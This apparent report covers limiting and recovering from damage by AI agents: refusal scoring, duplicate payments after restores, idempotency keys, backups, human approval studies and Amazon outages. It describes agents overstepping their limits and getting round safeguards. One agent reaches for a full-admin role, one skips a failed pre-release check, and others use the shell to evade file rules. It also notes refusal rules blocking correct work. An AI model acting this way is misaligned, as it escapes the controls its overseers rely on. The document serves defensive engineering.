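The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. In an invented example, the author is 95 per cent confident that cancelling a hotel booking works and sets the loss at 0.2. The score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.76, so POLAR blocks the booking.

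Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. For the airline, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest lost points. In the shop, five of the six models did worse, and the score of one of the strongest fell from 0.455 to 0.213. A simplified version of SagaLLM's compensation list beat the unguarded agent in only 7 of the 18 combinations.

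This is likely because the refusals stop correct actions as well as mistakes. Refusing a weak agent's bookings does little damage if they are often wrong, but most of the bookings a strong agent loses would have been correct. Current models are stronger still, so a strict refusal rule would probably lower their scores more. These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so POLAR may still be worthwhile where one wrong action is very expensive. In most businesses, it would be better to ask a person about a low-scoring action than to refuse it outright.

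### Why a restored agent may pay twice

An agent's checkpoint is a saved copy of its state, such as its conversation, plan and notes. Restoring it doesn't undo anything the agent has done elsewhere. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that was supposed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring an earlier checkpoint would have removed the agent's false belief that it had asked Alex, but its account would still have had the wrong name.

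With payments, a restore can make matters worse:

1. The system saves a checkpoint in which the agent's notes list a supplier's invoice 881, for £400, as unpaid.
2. The agent pays the invoice.
3. The program crashes before it saves another checkpoint.
4. The system restores the checkpoint from step 1.
5. The agent reads that invoice 881 is unpaid and pays it again.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same gap in software work, where a program requests a merge, receives confirmation that it succeeded, and crashes before recording it. Wang and colleagues cite a study of five agent frameworks in which researchers used a rollback to cause a double payment.

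The same thing can happen without a restore if the bank makes the payment but its reply gets lost. Wang and colleagues report in *UndoBench* (2026), a recovery benchmark, that agents that simply tried again after a lost reply repeated the outside effect in 53 per cent of trials. The benchmark's test set has only 12 groups of tasks, with one fault per run, so that rate may not apply elsewhere.

Payment companies have long used idempotency keys, unique labels that the customer's program sends with each request, to prevent duplicate charges. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested agents on six simulated services, including a billing service whose keys work like Stripe's. If a request repeats an earlier key and the same details, the service returns the original result without charging again. If the key is the same but the details differ, it rejects the request.

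Wang and colleagues found that leading models duplicated requests in 56 to 74 per cent of tests in which the request was still on its way or arrived twice. Attaching a key to every write cut the benchmark's duplicate rate from 28 to 4 per cent. *RetryBench* (2026) reports that none of 432 repeated requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from requests with a missing or changed key.

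An agent can easily change a key by accident. An ordinary program repeats a request by sending the same text again, but a model writes it afresh. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates its key as

k = hash(agent, type of action, details of the request, time period)

Suppose the agent's first payment request carries the note "Invoice 881" and its retry carries "Inv. 881, kettles". The notes differ, so the hash gives a new key and the bank treats the retry as a new payment. The key also changes if the agent retries in the next time period. If the program saved the first key and attached it to the retry, the bank would recognise the repeat.

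A program outside the model should therefore create the key from something that stays the same, such as the invoice number (`pay-invoice-881`), and save it before sending the request. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a key can also be too broad. If the shop used one key for each supplier, the bank would mistake next month's payment for a repeat of this month's. If the agent retries with the same key but changes the amount to £410, a service with rules like Stripe's rejects the request, and somebody can find out which amount is right.

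The agent could instead check whether the first payment went through before trying again. This often works, but some of the requests in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* took effect 90 seconds after they appeared to have failed. An agent that checks after 30 seconds finds no payment, sends another, and both go through. If the service doesn't accept idempotency keys, the agent can only wait or ask a person.

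A record of past actions gives some protection with services that don't accept keys. *ACRFence* (2026) places a program between the agent and its tools to log every irreversible call and its result. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log, ignoring differences such as a new time or request number. If a call has the same purpose as a logged one, the program returns the old result without running the call again. If the recipient or another important detail has changed, the program blocks the call, shows the agent the earlier entry, and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch of work. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a related system, Crab, that gives a restored agent saved responses so it doesn't repeat completed actions.

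This comparison can catch a reworded request that a hash would miss, but the language model can make mistakes, and might treat two legitimate £400 payments to the same supplier as one. ACRFence also depends on correctly identifying which calls are irreversible. The evidence for it so far is a prototype and demonstrations of the problem. The log must be stored outside the agent's checkpoint, or restoring the checkpoint will erase the entry for the payment. A company should use fixed keys wherever a service accepts them and keep a log for the rest.

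### How little research covers recovery

Researchers have paid far more attention to how agents store and find information than to how to repair what agents do with it. Of the 435 works in the survey *Always-On Agents*, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 27 offered some form of rollback. Those 27 include systems that only correct an agent's memory, systems that compensate for a half-finished job, and systems that undo effects outside the agent. The survey describes the last group as the rarest but doesn't count it separately.

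The share of surveyed works that include rollback rose from zero before 2025 to 9.5 per cent in 2026. The survey covers only some of the research and dates from June 2026, before most of the studies of repeated payments. None of the works it coded reported how often recovery succeeded after a fault or what resources it required.

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs. Few involved outside effects, but restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35. In most of the others, the agent would have repeated the fault, and in four, the error had already spread to information shared with other agents.

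The agents rarely repaired their own errors. In 68 of the runs, they had received or produced information that contradicted the error before the run failed, but they acted on it in only seven. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by trying again or changing the plan, and no response fully removed the error. Claude labeled the runs, with little human checking, but the results suggest that a restored agent needs to know why the last attempt failed. AgentRewind, one of the recovery systems that Wang and colleagues compare, resumes from a checkpoint with information about the previous attempt. For an agent that makes payments, that information should include every payment already sent.

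## Combining the limits: a worked example and its costs

Each limit prevents only some losses, so a company has to work out what the limits achieve together. In this invented example, an online shop receives 10,000 orders a day. It backs up its database every night and keeps the backups in the same cloud account as the live database. A coding agent works on the shop's software and can read a file containing an old token for the whole account.

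### What the agent can reach

The shop wants to lower W(K), the cost of the worst single action that the agent's credentials allow. Suppose an hour's outage costs £5,000. Each order record lost for good costs £30, including the refund or replacement, and losing the entire order history would cost £5 million. The shop has 500,000 customers, and a mistaken message costs £1 per recipient, mostly in staff time and vouchers.

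| Credential | Worst single call | Data lost | Outage | Effects on outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Account-wide cloud token | delete the live database and its backups | £5,000,000 | 48 hours, £240,000 | none | £5,240,000 |
| Email key | message every customer | none | none | £500,000 | £500,000 |
| Live database login | delete every table just before the nightly backup | £300,000 | 4 hours, £20,000 | none | £320,000 |
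| Release key | install a program that deletes every table | £300,000 | 4 hours, £20,000 | none | £320,000 |
| Payment key | refund the largest order | none | none | £2,000 | £2,000 |

Staff should make this list by searching the agent's files and settings, since they may not remember every key they left there. The account-wide token probably also gives access to the settings where the other keys are stored, so those keys belong on the list too.

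### Adding the limits one at a time

The shop starts by keeping a base backup in a second cloud account and copying the database's log there every minute. It receives about seven orders a minute (10,000 ÷ 1,440), so if the agent deletes the live database and the nightly backups, the shop loses about seven order records, which costs £210. During an evening peak with three times the usual trade, it would lose about 21 records. Rebuilding the database and servers takes eight hours, so the deletion now costs £210 + 8 × £5,000 = £40,210. But if the agent can reach any credential that allows it to delete the second copy, the shop could still lose £5.24 million.

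The worst action is now a message to every customer, which can't be undone by restoring a backup. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for several agents that share the same systems, makes each tool save what it would need to reverse a change before making it. For example, before deleting a database, the tool copies the database's structure and rows. External emails and payments can't be reversed this way, so the system holds each one until the agents ahead of the sender in the system's order have committed their work.

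The shop moves the email key to a separate program that sends at most 100 of the agent's messages a day. Order confirmations go through the shop's ordinary software and don't count towards the cap. A mistaken mailing by the agent now costs about £100 a day. The cap doesn't control what the messages contain, so a single email could still reveal one customer's address to another.

The table shows the effect of each limit when the shop adds them in this order.

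| Limit added | What it changes | What it leaves alone | Worst remaining action | W(K) |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| None | nothing | everything | delete the database and its backups | £5,240,000 |
| Log copied to a second account every minute | about seven orders at risk | outages, messages, refunds | message every customer | £500,000 |
| 100 messages a day | a mistaken mailing reaches 100 people | what the messages contain | delete the live database | £40,210 |
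| Staging-only token in place of the account-wide one | the agent can't delete live servers or disks | data inside the live database | delete every table | £20,000 |
| Read-only login to a replica in place of the live login | the agent's own queries can't change data | code the agent releases | release code that deletes every table | £20,000 |
| New code behind a flag, starting at 1% | most faults reach few customers | what that code can do to shared tables | release code that damages every order | £20,000 |

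If the shop had replaced the token first, W(K) would also have fallen to £500,000. But the second copy also protects against keys nobody has found yet, so it makes sense to start with the copy.

The last two limits don't lower W(K), because code running for a single customer can still change everyone's orders. They do make the damage less likely. To get below £20,000, the shop would have to restore its data faster. A delayed replica might cut the outage from four hours to one, but only if somebody noticed the mistake in time, so the shop shouldn't count on the shorter outage in its worst case.

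The payment key also needs a daily limit, because an agent stuck in a loop could make thousands of small refunds.

### Limits that fail together

Suppose two limits each fail once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If both limits depend on something that breaks once in 200 attempts, they fail together at least 50 times as often.

An administrator role that covers both cloud accounts is one such weakness. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case where someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, but an automatic check blocked the attempt. If the shop's agent got a role like that over both accounts, one cleanup command could delete the database and every copy, and the possible loss would return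 to £5.24 million.

The shop's deployment pipeline, the program that releases its code, could cause a similar failure. It might also apply migrations, set database permissions and configure the log copying, all with one powerful credential. The agent doesn't hold that credential, but it can edit the files that control the pipeline. If a reviewer missed a mistake in one of those edits, the pipeline could stop the log copying and give the agent's database role write permission. To avoid this, a program in the second account should fetch the log, and its settings should be stored where neither the agent nor the pipeline can change them.

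An agent may also be able to change its own limits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists edits to the agent's own permission settings among the actions that auto mode blocks by default. It also describes an agent that failed a pre-release check and tried again with an option that skipped it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 77 of them, an agent could use a shell command to get around rules that covered only its built-in file tools. Two limits enforced by the program that runs the agent may therefore both fail when the agent opens a shell.

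To find these weaknesses, staff can list every person, role and program that can change each limit. If one role can change three limits, the shop should assume that a mistake with that role can remove all three.

### A planned deletion and a timed restore

The eight-hour recovery is only an estimate until somebody tries it. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* advises companies to simulate outages in realistic conditions before they deploy agents. For the shop, a drill could go like this:

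1. Build a practice copy of the shop in a separate account, with as many orders as production but invented customers.
2. Try every call in the first table with copies of the agent's credentials, and check that the systems refuse the forbidden ones. Try to send a 101st message too.
3. Run a program that places a numbered test order every ten seconds.
4. Delete the practice database and its nightly backups without telling the staff on duty when it will happen.
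5. Have them restore the shop from the second account alone.
6. Stop the clock when a customer could place an order again.

The numbered orders show exactly where the restored data ends. Staff should record how long each stage takes, because a faster restore won't help much if they spend most of the outage looking for a password.

| Number to record | Plan | Result of an invented drill |
|---|---:|---:|
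| Deletion to first notice | 30 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Notice to start of restore | 30 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Restoring the database and servers | 5 hours | 5 hours 30 minutes |
| Checking the data and reopening | 2 hours | 3 hours 30 minutes |
| Total outage | 8 hours | 11 hours |
| Gap between the newest restored order and the deletion | 1 minute | 6 minutes |

At the shop's usual rate, a six-minute gap means about 42 lost orders, so deleting the live database would cost 42 × £30 + 11 × £5,000 = £56,260. The shop should use this figure instead of £40,210 until it fixes the causes. The gap suggests the log copying was running late.

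Staff should also record any forbidden call that succeeded and any step that only an absent colleague knew how to do. Permissions in the practice account may differ from those in production, so staff need to compare the two. They should repeat the drill every few months and whenever they change the roles or the backups.

### What the limits cost

Storage is a small part of the cost. If the shop produces 20 GB of logs a day and keeps them for 30 days, it stores 600 GB, which costs about £12 a month at an assumed 2p per GB. Suppose the second account and the replica cost £4,000 a year, and the engineers' time to set up and maintain all the limits costs £16,000. Twice a year, a fault that the agent could have repaired at night has to wait half an hour for a person, which adds £5,000. The total is about £25,000 a year.

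Together the limits lower W(K) by £5.22 million. If we ignore smaller accidents, they are worth their yearly cost of £25,000 when the chance of the worst accident is above about 0.5 per cent a year (£25,000 ÷ £5,220,000). The second copy alone lowers W(K) by £4.74 million. If it accounts for £5,000 of the yearly cost, it is worth the money when that chance is above about 0.1 per cent a year.

Nobody knows the true chance, but there is some evidence that companies can't count on recovering without preparation. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, 40 per cent involved harm that nobody could fully repair, and only 31 per cent involved harm that was easy to repair. People are probably more likely to report serious losses, so these shares may overstate the danger.

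Limits can also block legitimate work. In 41 of the reports, a sandbox did not suit the job, for example because it stopped a test suite or a build. Repeated offers to run failed commands outside the sandbox then push people to turn it off altogether. Anthropic's automatic check makes this less of a problem, because it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary calls by its staff's agents. At that rate, about four calls would be wrongly blocked in a day of 1,000, and the agent can usually find another way.

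The replica's delay is another small cost, since the agent may have to wait and repeat a query about a customer's latest order.

### The Amazon retail outages and the case for human review

A company could avoid some of this engineering by having an experienced person check the agent's work. A reviewer can spot mistakes that a permission system can't, such as a wrong price or a misunderstood request. Wharton recommends senior review of AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, legal compliance or customers.

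Amazon's retail site suffered several outages in early March 2026. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, puts the losses at 120,000 orders on 2 March, when the checkout showed wrong delivery times, and 6.3 million on 5 March. The 5 March outage followed a change to the live system that skipped Amazon's formal documentation and approval process.

Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, summarises a *Financial Times* report that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It says none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

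In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) adds that the *Financial Times* saw two versions of a document for a meeting about the outages. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but that reference was removed from the second.

Amazon also reportedly began a 90-day "code safety reset" that required two people to review each change to about 335 critical systems. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the reset and Amazon's denial of a sign-off rule for AI-assisted work. Both can be true if the review requirement applied whether or not an engineer had used AI.

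Wharton treats the disputed rule as fact, but it is safer to rely on what the accounts have in common. If the internal documents are right, the largest outage came from a change that nobody had formally approved, which strongly supports requiring review. Amazon blames systems that let one team's error have "broader impact than it should have", which supports limiting how far any change can reach. The outages didn't turn the company against the tools. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a memo published in October, told engineers that AI would be at the centre of their work.

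### How carefully people read an agent's requests

Two colleagues studying a documented change have a different task from a developer answering dozens of permission prompts a day. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of such prompts. That rate alone proves little, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the request came early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting that check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and developers protecting their own data may well be more careful.

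Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested ones. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 actions, or about eight seconds each. Twelve of the 34 people in this group let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete.

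Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but then approved most of the unrequested actions that came up and blocked only about 40 per cent.

Developers who check code carefully don't always check commands as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who hadn't. These habits are self-reported. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

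Suppose the shop had no cap on messages and relied on two reviewers who each catch 60 per cent of bad requests. If they judge independently, a mistaken message to every customer gets past both 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If the second trusts the first, the message gets past both 40 per cent of the time. Either way, the possible loss is still £500,000.

Review therefore works best for a few important actions that the fixed limits can't cover, such as a migration that deletes a column. The request should include how many rows or people the action would affect and whether a tested backup exists. In the survey, developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands without scrutiny. Anthropic's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3 per cent of single permission requests. Many probably just wanted a different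 approach, but they seem to have read the plans.

Approval can't repair anything, either. As *Can You Undo It?* points out, the company still has to supply the backups and the recovery commands.

### If models get better

Better models might eventually make these limits look like a waste of money. Automatic checks already seem to do better than hurried people. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so the kind of work they did may explain some of the difference.

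In a test published in March 2026, the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For high-stakes changes to production, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee fewer accidents. If an agent makes one serious mistake in 100,000 actions and takes 1,000 actions a day, the shop can expect an accident about every 100 days. If the shop switches to a model that is ten times as reliable but gives it ten times as much work, accidents will be just as frequent. Each one could also do more damage if the shop has since given the agent more access.

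A more capable model may not be able to correct mistakes that start with bad or missing information, such as the outdated wiki at Amazon. In 28 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the user's instructions had dropped out of the agent's working context during a long session. The researchers point out that a better model alone can't solve this, because it wouldn't have the instructions either.

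A better model is a good reason to remove permission prompts and let the agent work for longer without interruption. But it is still worth keeping a second backup that can't be deleted by the same command as the first, because the extra copy costs little and companies usually keep backups even when their best engineers do the work.

### Whether a limited agent is still useful

On the other hand, an agent with this many restrictions may not be worth having. If it had to ask permission before every change, the shop's developers might finish sooner by doing the work themselves. The best solution is to make changes easy to undo, so that the agent needs to ask less often.

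Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes to files on a developer's computer in a temporary layer until the user accepts them. The agent can also return to an earlier state if something goes wrong. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 per cent of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less often. In another 11 tasks, the researchers hid destructive side effects in the commands. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. YoloFS can't recall an email or restore a cloud database, but it shows that at least some protection needn't reduce what an agent gets done.

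Developers may also delegate more to agents if they can limit the damage. Wu and colleagues asked people what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, and in more than half of the responses they wanted agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible.

The shop's agent can still change anything in staging, query the replica, write migrations and release new code to one customer in a hundred. It can't send a marketing campaign or repair the live database at night. The delayed repairs are a real loss, which the shop can reduce by giving the agent narrow tools for common emergencies, such as one that restarts a web server at most three times an hour. Requests that staff approve every week without changes are good candidates for such tools.
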